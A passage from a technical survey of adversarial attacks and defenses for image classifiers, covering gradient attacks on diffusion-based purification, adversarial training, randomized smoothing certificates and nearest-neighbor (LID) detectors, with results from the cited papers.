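1. Draw random Gaussian noise n and mix it with the input to get √a · x + √(1 − a) · n, where a is a constant between 0 and 1.
2. Use the network to estimate the noise in the current picture, remove a small part of it, and add a little fresh noise.
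3. Repeat step 2 until no noise should remain, which takes 100 repetitions in the standard CIFAR-10 setting.
4. Classify the result.

In that setting, a is about 0.9. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models usually use. A perturbation of 8/255 is at most 0.063 on the same scale, so the noise is about five times as large.

More noise masks more of the perturbation but also erases more of the picture. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that as they added more noise, accuracy on unattacked pictures fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose at first and then fell.

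Every step in this procedure has a derivative, so an attacker could in principle compute the exact gradient for each draw of the noise and average the gradients with EOT, without BPDA. Memory limits this approach, because backpropagation normally stores the values at every layer of the network for every denoising step. Lee and Kim could fit 20 steps into 40 gigabytes. Memory use grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so 100 steps would need about 200 gigabytes.

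The attack is also slow. A single experiment took Lee and Kim almost ten days on one A100 graphics processor, with 200 attack steps, 20 draws per step and only 30 runs of the denoising network per purification.

### Substitutes for the exact gradient

The substitute that takes the least compute is BPDA with the identity, which skips the purifier on the backward pass. Before Lee and Kim's study, most researchers who proposed diffusion defenses treated BPDA as the strongest white-box attack available.

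Nie's group instead used the adjoint method, which treats the denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation backward in time to get the gradient. This method needs little memory, and the gradient would be exact if the computer could solve both equations perfectly. In practice, the gradient's accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

Lee and Kim proposed a third option, which they call a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in a few large steps or many small ones, so the attacker builds a purifier with fewer steps and backpropagates through it. This shorter purifier replaces the real one in both passes, not just the backward pass as in BPDA, and the attacker uses the real one only to test the finished example. Replacing the purifier in both passes failed against PixelDefend, but here the shorter purifier and the real one use the same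 network to do the same job.

The tests of DiffPure used 512 CIFAR-10 images, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 20 draws per attack step. The BPDA attack ran for 100 steps and the other attacks for 200.

| Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA, skipping the purifier | 81.5% |
| Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| Shorter process, 4 denoising steps | 62.9% |
| Shorter process, 10 denoising steps | 50.1% |
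| Shorter process, 20 denoising steps | 46.8% |

The paper's summary table attributes the 46.8% to a "full-gradient" attack, but the DiffPure figure comes from the 20-step process. Accuracy was still falling as the process grew longer, so the exact gradient might have lowered accuracy further.

A second experiment also suggests that the adjoint gradients were at fault. Lee and Kim attacked a deterministic version of DiffPure with only ten denoising steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Robust accuracy was 70.5% with the adjoint method and 36.0% with the exact gradient. Using gradients from a shorter, four-step process gave nearly the same result as the exact gradient, 36.4%.

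The adjoint method can make a harmful defense look useful. SODEF, a defense based on differential equations rather than diffusion, appeared to raise accuracy under attack from 53.7% to 57.8%. Attacking with direct backpropagation reduced accuracy to 49.3%, lower than without the defense.

### Exact gradients through checkpointing

Gradient checkpointing saves memory by repeating some of the computation. Applied to a diffusion purifier, it works like this:

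1. Run the purifier forward and save only the picture after each denoising step, along with the random noise.
2. Compute the classifier's loss and its gradient with respect to the purified picture.
3. Load the picture from just before the last denoising step and run that step again, this time storing the values at every layer.
4. Backpropagate through that one step and discard the stored values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each earlier denoising step, until the gradient reaches the input.

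The attacker holds at most one step's layers in memory at a time. The saved images take up little space, since a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers. Each gradient requires roughly one extra forward run of the purifier.

In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) call their version segment-wise forwarding-backwarding. Its memory use stayed almost constant for up to 1,000 diffusion steps, while an earlier method that stored everything could not reach 30 steps on the same GPU.

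They also worried that the gradient would vanish over such a long computation, so they added a second loss. If xₜ is the noisy picture at noise level t on the way up and xₜ′ is the picture at the same level on the way down, the attack maximizes

classification loss + λ · (weighted average distance between xₜ and xₜ′)

The second term pushes the denoising away from an accurate reconstruction. At high noise levels, its gradient passes through only a few denoising steps before reaching the input, so it is less likely to vanish.

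DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.9% at 8/255, compared with 70.6% for an adjoint attack and 78.1% for BPDA. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, it lowered accuracy to 28.1%, compared with 40.9% for the adjoint attack. DiffAttack differs from these attacks in both its gradient and its loss, so the comparisons don't show how much the extra loss contributed. Lee and Kim had reached almost the same figure on CIFAR-10 with approximate gradients and an ordinary loss. All of DiffAttack's reported accuracies are multiples of 1/128, which suggests it was tested on 128 images. If so, a result near 47% would have a standard error of more than four percentage points.

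### Why skipping the purifier fails

BPDA's failure here is a little surprising, since it broke PixelDefend with what was probably the same surrogate. One difference is that PixelDefend changes each pixel by at most a small amount, while DiffPure adds heavy noise to the image and then reconstructs much of its detail.

A simplified example shows what the identity leaves out. Suppose each denoising step shrinks a fine, speckled pattern by 3% and a broad, smooth one by 0.1%, and the classifier is ten times as sensitive to the fine pattern as to the broad one. After 100 steps, about 5% of the fine pattern and 90% of the broad one remain.

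| Pattern | Sensitivity of the classifier | Share surviving purification | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Broad | 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

The identity approximation passes back the classifier's own sensitivities, 10 and 1, so the attacker uses nearly the whole budget on a pattern that the purifier removes. The true gradient is larger along the broad pattern. More attack steps would not correct this error, because it has the same direction at every step.

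The example also suggests why purifiers with many steps need not have vanishing gradients. Each denoising step changes the image only slightly, so its derivative can stay close to 1 for patterns that the purifier preserves.

### How the choice of attack changes the rankings

Evaluation with BPDA also overstated the robustness of other purifiers. In Lee and Kim's tests at 8/255, ADP's robust accuracy fell from 66.9% with BPDA to 33.5% with exact gradients. DISCO, which uses a different kind of network to restore each pixel, fell from 47.2% to zero.

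GDMP, a diffusion purifier with four rounds of noising and denoising, shows a further problem. Its designers worried that purification might change the content of a picture, so they guide each denoising step to keep the result similar to the input. Lee and Kim compared two measures of similarity, mean squared error and SSIM, with a version that had no guidance:

| Guidance | No attack | BPDA | Shorter process |
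|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Mean squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

The SSIM version is by far the least robust of the three under the stronger attack. Guidance pulls the output back toward the input, which includes the attacker's perturbation. All three versions look equally robust under BPDA, so a designer who relied on that attack would choose SSIM for its accuracy on unattacked images.

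The choice of attack also affects how purification compares with adversarial training. DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack's mode for randomized defenses, about the same as the 63.4% of an adversarially trained network of the same design. PGD with EOT reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.8%, while the adversarially trained network kept 66.0%. Adding purification to one adversarially trained classifier lowered its accuracy under attack from 69.0% to 58.2%, and to 53.0% with more noise.

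Lee and Kim's own defense uses eight rounds of purification, with less noise in the early rounds. It kept 88.4% accuracy against BPDA with EOT and 55.8% against the strongest of six attacks that backpropagated through a shorter purification process. The attackers could not backpropagate through the full defense, so the second figure is also only an upper estimate of its robust accuracy.

### DiffBreak and errors in exact gradients

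Checkpointing is exact in theory, but a program can still compute the wrong derivative. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined earlier attack code and found several problems:

- Attacks averaged too few draws because standard programs purified them one at a time. Running them in parallel allowed up to 128 draws on CIFAR-10.
- A widely used library for differential equations rounds the time values. If checkpointing code ignores this, the forward and backward passes run the denoising network at slightly different noise levels.
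- Some code drew new random noise when it repeated a denoising step. This hardly affects DiffPure, where the added noise cancels out of the derivative, but it can spoil the gradient when guidance depends on the noise.
- The code ignored the gradient that reaches the input through guidance. Some recent purifiers start from pure noise and use the input only as guidance, so omitting this path removes all the information about how the input affects the output.
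- The code for DiffHammer, another attack on diffusion purifiers, implemented Lee and Kim's shorter process incorrectly.

With these errors corrected, AutoAttack did significantly better than the earlier attacks, even when the evaluators purified each finished example only once, as in earlier papers. Kassis and colleagues also report that the extra loss in DiffAttack and the changes in DiffHammer made attacks weaker than standard attacks with accurate gradients.

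They offer a theorem to explain this, in which the attack optimizes the weights of the denoising network. Although the stored weights never change, the proof treats them as implicitly dependent on the input. In practice, an attacker can steer the denoiser's output as well as the classifier's, because the denoiser is a neural network with a usable gradient.

*ADBM* (2024), which proposes another diffusion purifier, also describes earlier tests of DiffPure as insufficient. Its evaluation uses PGD with checkpointed gradients, many attack steps, and many random draws.

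### Repeated attempts and voting

DiffBreak reports lower robustness partly because it judges the defense by a stricter standard. Kassis and colleagues purify each adversarial example several times and count the attack as successful if the classifier errs on any run. By this measure, with corrected gradients, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%.

That figure can't be compared with the 46.8% above, because it includes the risk from repeated attempts, which Lucas and colleagues called the Nag Factor.

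A defender can reduce this risk by purifying each picture many times and taking a majority vote. Kassis and colleagues found that voting gave a partial but meaningful gain against attacks with the usual limits. Lee and Kim found that averaging over several runs raised accuracy on unattacked pictures, by 8.2 percentage points in one setting with 40 runs, but left accuracy on attacked pictures about the same. These findings are compatible because a vote can correct rare mistakes on individual runs without helping on pictures that most runs get wrong.

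Hill and colleagues argued in 2020 that a fair test of random purification should target the classifier's average over many runs. A single run may be right or wrong by luck, but the average is a nearly fixed function that the defender can deploy. Targeting the average matches the attack's objective to the defense and prevents an attacker from claiming success because of one unlucky draw.

The argument holds only if the deployed system actually averages, which multiplies the computation needed for every classification. Hill's defense kept 54.9% accuracy against BPDA with EOT at 8/255, but the results for ADP suggest that its accuracy might be lower against an attack using exact gradients.

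Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all purifications can give an ineffective gradient. If the gradients from half the runs favor brightening a pixel and those from the other half favor darkening it, the average is close to zero, although either change might fool many runs. DiffHammer concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to attack. DiffBreak's results cast doubt on DiffHammer's practical advantage, but the two groups used different gradient code.

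### Low-frequency attacks and a different budget

DiffBreak's strongest result, about 0% robust accuracy even with majority voting, comes from another attack, which Kassis and colleagues adapted from a method for removing watermarks from images. The attack makes coordinated changes across neighboring pixels, forming broad patterns that denoising is less likely to remove.

The attack also limits perturbations by LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on a neural network's internal features, instead of by ℓ∞ distance. A broad change in brightness or color can look minor but change many pixel values by more than 8/255. The 0% accuracy therefore shows that diffusion purification fails against perturbations that are small under LPIPS, but not that DiffPure's accuracy is zero under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

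*TARO* (2026) independently repeated the result, reporting 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for both a version of DiffPure and a simpler one-step denoiser under the low-frequency attack, with 20 draws per step.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tried to compare PGD with EOT and DiffBreak's low-frequency attack at equal perturbation budgets. It ran PGD with EOT on ImageNet pictures at 4/255, measured an LPIPS distance of 0.0258 for the resulting examples, and gave DiffBreak's attack the same LPIPS limit. DiffBreak's attack was less effective than PGD under that limit, which suggests that some of its success comes from a larger perturbation budget. However, the examples were made on one purifier and tested on others, and PGD with EOT was the paper's own attack.

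### Attacks that know the noise

If a white-box attacker knows in advance which random values the defense will draw, the purifier becomes a fixed function. If the attack then succeeds, the defense depended on the attacker's uncertainty about those values, but if it still fails, the purifier may be removing the perturbation.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) calls this the deterministic white-box setting. It concludes that diffusion purifiers rely on randomness to evade effective attack directions and can't remove adversarial perturbations by themselves. It proposes training the diffusion model on adversarial examples too.

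Lucas and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from their fixed-noise experiment, crediting most of DiffPure's robustness to cleaning. But their attack came from AutoAttack, which was much weaker than PGD with EOT in Lee and Kim's tests with fresh noise. A stronger attack on the fixed-noise version could reduce the share of robustness credited to cleaning.

An attacker who knows the noise has an unrealistic advantage against a system that draws new noise each time, so the experiment's result does not estimate accuracy in use. The experiment is useful for diagnosis because the gradient needs no averaging and one common source of error disappears.

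Some defenders have responded by adding randomness. In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) estimate the clean image at every denoising step and then add entirely new noise to the estimate. Accuracy under PGD with EOT rose steadily as they increased the share of new noise.

That pattern could mean a stronger defense or a weaker attack, because more randomness makes a fixed number of draws less representative. Zhang and colleagues used 200 forward steps. At the same noise level, Lee and Kim found no benefit from randomness during denoising, with 50.4% accuracy for a sampler that added fresh noise and 51.3% for one that added none. Increasing the number of draws along with the noise, or repeating the attack with known noise, would help distinguish the two explanations.

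### Recent evaluations

In July 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* still included BPDA with EOT among its comparison attacks but described it as ineffective against diffusion purifiers. Its own attack, PGDTransfer, adds little to Lee and Kim's method. It backpropagates through a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps and averages five draws at each of 40 attack steps.

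The researchers made adversarial examples against this short purifier and tested them on eight others, including a blurring filter, JPEG compression, DiffPure and several newer diffusion defenses. They used 500 ImageNet images that every system had classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The examples succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, although the attack never used the target purifiers' gradients or outputs. All the systems used the same undefended ResNet-50 classifier, which the attacker knew, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could succeed without knowing the classifier.

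One of the eight targets was SSNI, from *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025). SSNI sets the amount of noise for each image based on the size of the image's estimated score. The input therefore also affects the output through the noise level, which the identity surrogate ignores. A thorough white-box test would need to include this effect in the gradient or search over noise levels. The 80.4% is an average over all eight purifiers, so it doesn't show how robust SSNI is.

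*TARO* proposes a purifier that optimizes the image using a diffusion model, and reports that it withstands DiffBreak's low-frequency attack much better than DiffPure does. It also withstood adversarial examples made on DiffPure. Attacking TARO directly is the more relevant test, because a perturbation fitted to DiffPure need not be the best one against a different procedure. Even the direct result depends on how accurately the attack differentiates TARO's optimization, since earlier tests of DiffPure went wrong by differentiating its purification inaccurately.

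Surviving BPDA with EOT alone is weak evidence that a new purifier is robust, however many steps and draws the attack uses. DiffPure kept 81.5% accuracy in such a test with 100 steps, 20 draws and 512 images. A more informative evaluation would start with checkpointed gradients and compare them with a shorter process.

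## Adversarial training and randomized smoothing: robustness without hidden gradients

BPDA and EOT recover gradients that a defense has hidden, so they add little against adversarial training and randomized smoothing, which don't hide gradients. Adversarial training changes a network's weights to make adversarial examples within the perturbation budget harder to find. Randomized smoothing comes with a proof that no adversarial examples exist within some distance of a given image.

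### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average loss over the training pictures x with labels y:

minimize over θ: E[L(x, y; θ)]

Mądry's group replaced the loss on each picture with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimize over θ: E[max L(x + δ, y; θ)], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

The attacker controls the inner maximum and the defender the outer minimum. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it:

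1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Run PGD on each one against the network's current weights.
3. Change the weights slightly to lower the loss on the resulting adversarial examples.
4. Repeat with the next batch, running PGD afresh because the weights have changed.

The trained network is an ordinary one, with no non-differentiable step for BPDA to replace and no randomness for EOT to average. Training can still mask gradients if the attack in step 2 is too crude, as happened with one-step attacks on ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues gave two reasons for thinking this had not happened to Mądry's network: their attacks succeeded on some pictures, and the original evaluation had already run all the tests for obfuscated gradients.

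Mądry's network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. The other defense without obfuscated gradients, cascade adversarial training, saves computation by making iterative adversarial examples on one network and adding them to the training set of a second. The second network otherwise trains on one-step examples. The defense kept 15% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where Mądry's network kept over 70%. Its creators had claimed only slightly higher accuracy, because they had tested it with a strong attack.

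Later adversarially trained networks are more robust. One kept 63.4% accuracy against AutoAttack in Lee and Kim's 2023 tests, at nearly the same budget. In 2018 Athalye's group also noted that adversarial training was hard to carry out on ImageNet, and that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness to changes measured by other norms. ImageNet is no longer a serious obstacle, since Räber's group tested eleven adversarially trained ImageNet models in 2025.

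All these figures are upper estimates, as in any test that relies on an attack.

### Classifying many noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. Given a picture x, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies, runs f on each, and returns the most frequent label:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + n) = c)

Here n is a list of independent random numbers, one for each pixel value, with standard deviation σ. Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for this method, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest one possible without further information about f. If f gives the most frequent class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g returns the same class for every picture within an ℓ2 distance of

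R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ(z) gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two terms are 2.33 and −2.33, so R ≈ 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 1 is enough to change one value from black to white, or 1,000 values by eight brightness levels each.

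### Why no attack inside the radius can succeed

Suppose there are only two classes and f labels 99% of the noisy copies correctly. An attacker who adds δ to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ, and needs f to mislabel more than half of it. The moved cloud overlaps the original, so f's high accuracy on the original limits how much of the moved cloud it can mislabel.

The proof asks which f would help the attacker most. It must mislabel exactly 1% of the original cloud, and that 1% should lie where the move adds the most probability. The answer is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. With σ = 0.5, this boundary is 1.16 from the original picture. After a move of length d toward it, the worst possible f still labels a share Φ(2.33 − d/0.5) of the copies correctly:

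| Length of the attacker's change | Copies labeled correctly, worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 25% |

As long as the change is smaller than 1.16, the correct label keeps its majority for any f. This holds however the attacker found δ and whether or not f is differentiable, so it covers PGD, BPDA, EOT and any future attack.

The theorem does not cover changes longer than the radius. For any such change, some f with the same two probabilities would make g give a wrong answer, but the actual f may be much better than the worst one. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which g never changes its answer, yet the certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero.

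### What sampling leaves to chance

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on an estimate. The program first classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most frequent class, then 100,000 new copies to find a lower bound on that class's probability. It assigns the remaining probability to the runner-up, which simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). The program abstains if the lower bound is not above one half.

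The lower limit is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. For CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, that means at most ten false certificates on average. An attacker who changes the picture cannot affect this error rate, because the program draws its noise afterwards.

The limited sample size also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Each certificate took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

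A deployed system would normally classify fewer copies and skip the certificate. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of pictures, mostly ones that g would have got wrong. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still push the correct class's share down to just over half, so that the program abstains because the vote is too close. Such an attack rarely produces a wrong answer.

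The certificate also says only that the label is stable, and a wrong label can be stable too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that g labels correctly and with a radius of at least r. These are the results of Cohen's group on CIFAR-10:

| Noise σ | No attack | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
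| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros appear because the certified radius is capped at 0.95 for σ = 0.25. More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to recognize. At σ = 1.00, accuracy without an attack is about half that of the undefended network Athalye's group used, which was 95% accurate. Apart from a small sampling error, the certified figures are lower bounds on accuracy under attack, while testing with an attack gives an upper bound.

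### When a network learns to ignore the randomness

Random resizing and the Barrage of Random Transforms also classify randomly altered pictures, but neither has a certificate. In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that making such defenses accurate weakens their protection. An ordinary network makes too many mistakes on transformed pictures, so the defender retrains it on them. If the network learns to give every transformed picture the same label as the original, the transformations no longer affect the label and offer no protection.

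They illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. One class is centered on +1 and the other on −1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defense adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. Retraining moves the decision boundary from 0 to 1 to compensate for the average shift, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining noise. With σ = 1 and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5, their formulas give these values:

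| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Random shift, retrained, with a vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, the share of initially correct answers that remain correct under attack. By that measure, the defense helps at first and loses its benefit as the classifier adapts. The last column, which counts all inputs as robust accuracy usually does, shows the opposite pattern. The random shift initially lowered accuracy under attack, and retraining and voting only restored what was lost. So in this example the defense never protected the classifier. Gao's group comes close to this conclusion when it attributes the apparent robustness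 of such defenses to the errors they introduce.

Their experiments on Imagenette also exclude inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack. With up to six of the Barrage's transformations, retraining raised accuracy on unattacked pictures above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost never worked before retraining and worked much more often afterwards. A network that cannot recognize noisy pictures is also hard to steer toward a chosen label, so the early failures are weak evidence of security.

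That experiment uses the same Gaussian noise as randomized smoothing, but its results don't contradict the certificate. The attacker could change every pixel value by 8/255, which allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 12 in a 224 by 224 pixel image, while the certified radii on ImageNet reach only about 3.5.

Smoothing depends on f learning to ignore the noise, which Gao's group considers fatal, because the radius grows as f does so. Cohen's group found that certified accuracy was highest when they trained f with the same amount of noise that g would use. A network can ignore every resizing and still react to a small change in pixel values, because no resizing resembles that change. Gaussian noise, however, reaches every direction in which an attacker could move the picture, so a network that mostly ignores it cannot have an error region too close by. A useful network cannot ignore Gaussian noise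 completely, because the noise can turn any picture into any other, and f would have to give nearly every possible picture the same label.

Smoothing's certificate concerns the majority label, which is a fixed function of the picture, so the defense also does not rely on the attacker being unable to predict the noise. This is consistent with the fixed-noise results of Lucas and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues similarly concluded from the defenses they broke that adding randomness rarely helps without a principled reason for it.

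Attackers can break many random preprocessors without EOT. Gao's group repeated earlier attacks with one draw per step instead of 10 to 40, in some cases using smaller steps or more of them. The attacks still succeeded every time on random resizing and stochastic activation pruning, 99.0% of the time on the input transformations of Guo's group, and 96.1% of the time on The Odds Are Odd. For these defenses, the errors of single draws evidently averaged out over the steps. EOT helped more against heavy Gaussian noise. At σ = 0.5, a targeted attack with 100 steps of ten draws succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw.

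### Averaged gradients as a training tool

Cohen's group trained f on pictures with random noise, which prepares it for typical noisy copies but not for an attacker. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) added adversarial training, which required an attack on g. Cohen's group had tried attacking g with EOT in its original form, averaging the loss over 1,000 noisy copies at each of 20 steps, but acknowledged that this was not quite the right objective.

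Salman and colleagues average the probabilities before taking the logarithm because g combines the predictions on all the copies. Averaging the losses would give too much weight to copies that the network already gets wrong, as in the attacks on random transformations.

Salman's group used this attack, SmoothAdv, in every round of training:

1. Draw between one and eight samples of noise for each training picture.
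2. Run several steps of PGD, estimating each gradient from those samples.
3. Add the same samples to the finished adversarial example, and train f to label the noisy copies correctly.

Reusing the noise saves computation, but the perturbation can overfit to a few samples, as happened with the 21 padding patterns in the original test of random resizing. The evaluation therefore used up to 128 samples, and using more helped little.

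The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the best network at each radius.

| Training | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only (Cohen and colleagues) | 61% | 43% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| Noise and SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy at r = 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. Ordinary adversarial training of f, which ignores the noise, gave noticeably worse certificates.

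With randomized smoothing, a weak training attack may lead to a worse network, but the certificate remains valid because it comes from a separate calculation after training. A weak attack is therefore much less dangerous than with thermometer encoding, ME-Net or the random transformations of Sitawarin's group, where weak training attacks left the network unprepared for stronger ones.

Salman's group also tried an attack on g that needs no derivative of f. For Gaussian noise, the gradient of the average probability equals the average of n · q / σ², where q is the probability the network gives to the correct label on the copy with noise n. The attacker only has to run f forward, so a non-differentiable f would require no BPDA surrogate. In practice the attack was weak, probably because the estimate varies too much from sample to sample.

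We can also compare the certificates with the accuracy of adversarial training. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, so a certificate with a radius of 1.75 covers every attack within that ℓ∞ budget. SmoothAdv certified 24% of the test pictures at this radius. Mądry's network classified 47% correctly under attack at nearly the same budget, but a better attack could still lower that figure.

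## Nearest-neighbor detection and discrete inputs: no useful local gradient

A derivative describes a function only very close to a point. If the function's slope changes within a single attack step, even an exact derivative can point the wrong way, and neither BPDA nor EOT necessarily corrects it. This happens with a detector that compares each image with its nearest neighbors, with networks whose outputs jump when the input changes slightly, and with text.

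### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tried to distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary pictures by how quickly the number of neighbors grows with distance. If points are spread evenly, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbors on a line, quadruples it on a plane, and multiplies it by 2^m in m dimensions. The distances from a point to its neighbors therefore give an estimate of the dimension of the data around it, called the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

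If r₁ to r_k are the distances from x to its k nearest neighbors in a batch of clean pictures, in increasing order, the estimate is

LID(x) = −[(1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹

Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7, while distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. Ma et al. expected adversarial examples to have high LIDs because natural pictures occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pictures, and an attack that can change every pixel will probably push a picture off it.

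Their detector measures distances between activations rather than pixels. For CIFAR-10, it computes one LID at each of 26 layers, using the 20 nearest neighbors among 100 clean pictures. A logistic regression then uses the 26 values to classify the input as adversarial or not. Against C&W examples, the detector's AUC was 98.9%, meaning that it had a 98.9% chance of rating a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random harmless one.

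Ma and colleagues said that their main goal was to characterize adversarial examples, not to build a pure defense. But they also tried an adaptive attack, which minimized

‖x − x′‖² + α · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ(LID(x′)))

The first loss is low when the classifier is wrong, and the second is low when the LID is low. The attack failed on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Against a simpler detector that used only one layer, it failed 95.7% of the time. They concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective does not make detection harder. But this attack has no limit on the size of the perturbation, so Athalye and colleagues took its failure as a sign that the optimizer had got stuck.

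### When the neighbors change

In their appendix, Athalye's group call the nearest-neighbor search non-differentiable and later call the LID computation differentiable. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the distances to a fixed list of neighbors have ordinary derivatives, but the list changes abruptly as the image changes, and the derivative doesn't account for points that are about to join it.

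Suppose a layer has two activations, and the clean pictures lie at A = (−4, 0), B = (5, 0) and C = (0, 3). The attacker starts at (0, 0) and can move only left or right. With k = 2 neighbors, the formula becomes 2 / log(r₂/r₁).

| Position | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | LID, original neighbors | Actual LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 3.04 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
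| 1.0 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.16 | 4.4 | 8.5 |

At the start, the nearest neighbors are C and A, and the derivative correctly shows that moving right lowers the LID. Beyond 0.5, B replaces A and the LID rises. An attacker who follows the gradient settles at 0.5 with an LID of 5.1. Position 4.5, close to B, has an LID of only 0.8, but the attacker would have to pass through much higher values to reach it. BPDA doesn't obviously help, because the derivative is already correct for the current neighbors and a useful surrogate would have to account for the later ones.

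Athalye's group found that gradient attacks with an LID penalty produced images that either failed to fool the classifier or failed to escape the detector. They therefore ignored the detector and ran a high-confidence attack on the classifier alone. This attack continues past the decision boundary until the wrong class's pre-softmax score leads by a chosen margin, κ. The detector passed 97% of the resulting examples as benign, compared with 98% of unaltered test images.

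The reported accuracies do not quite agree. The summary table gives 5% at a budget of 0.031, while the appendix gives 2% at 0.015, although a larger budget should never help the defender. If the 3% of examples that the detector caught were counted as failed attacks, the appendix figure would rise to about 5%, but the budgets would still differ. By either figure, the detector added almost no protection.

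Ma's group had trained the detector on low-confidence examples, so training on higher-confidence ones might have fixed the detector. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) tested this on CIFAR-10 with C&W examples at five confidence levels.

| Confidence κ | Detected after training on the same κ | Detected after training on all five |
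|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 43% | 43% |
| 30 | 43% | 44% |
| 40 | 40% | 42% |

Even a detector trained on the same attack it was tested against missed most of the high-confidence examples. Its AUC, which does not depend on the detection threshold, fell from 99% to 83%. Training on all five confidence levels made it worse on the easiest examples without helping much on the others. The elastic-net attack, which also penalizes the sum of absolute pixel changes, evaded detection more than half the time at κ = 0 when the detector was trained on that attack.

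Lu and colleagues also made adversarial examples on a different network and transferred them. On MNIST, elastic-net examples at κ = 40 reduced the target classifier's accuracy to about 2%, and the detector caught 31% of them. The same experiment on CIFAR-10 is a weaker test of the detector, because the classifier still labeled about 70% of the transferred examples correctly.

High LID thus seems to be a by-product of certain attacks, a possibility Athalye's group had raised. High-confidence adversarial examples also don't evade every detector. The detector in The Odds Are Odd caught PGD's examples largely because they were too confident.

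### k-winners-take-all networks

Some defenses create the same difficulty throughout the network. Xiao and colleagues (2020) replaced the usual activation function with k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero:

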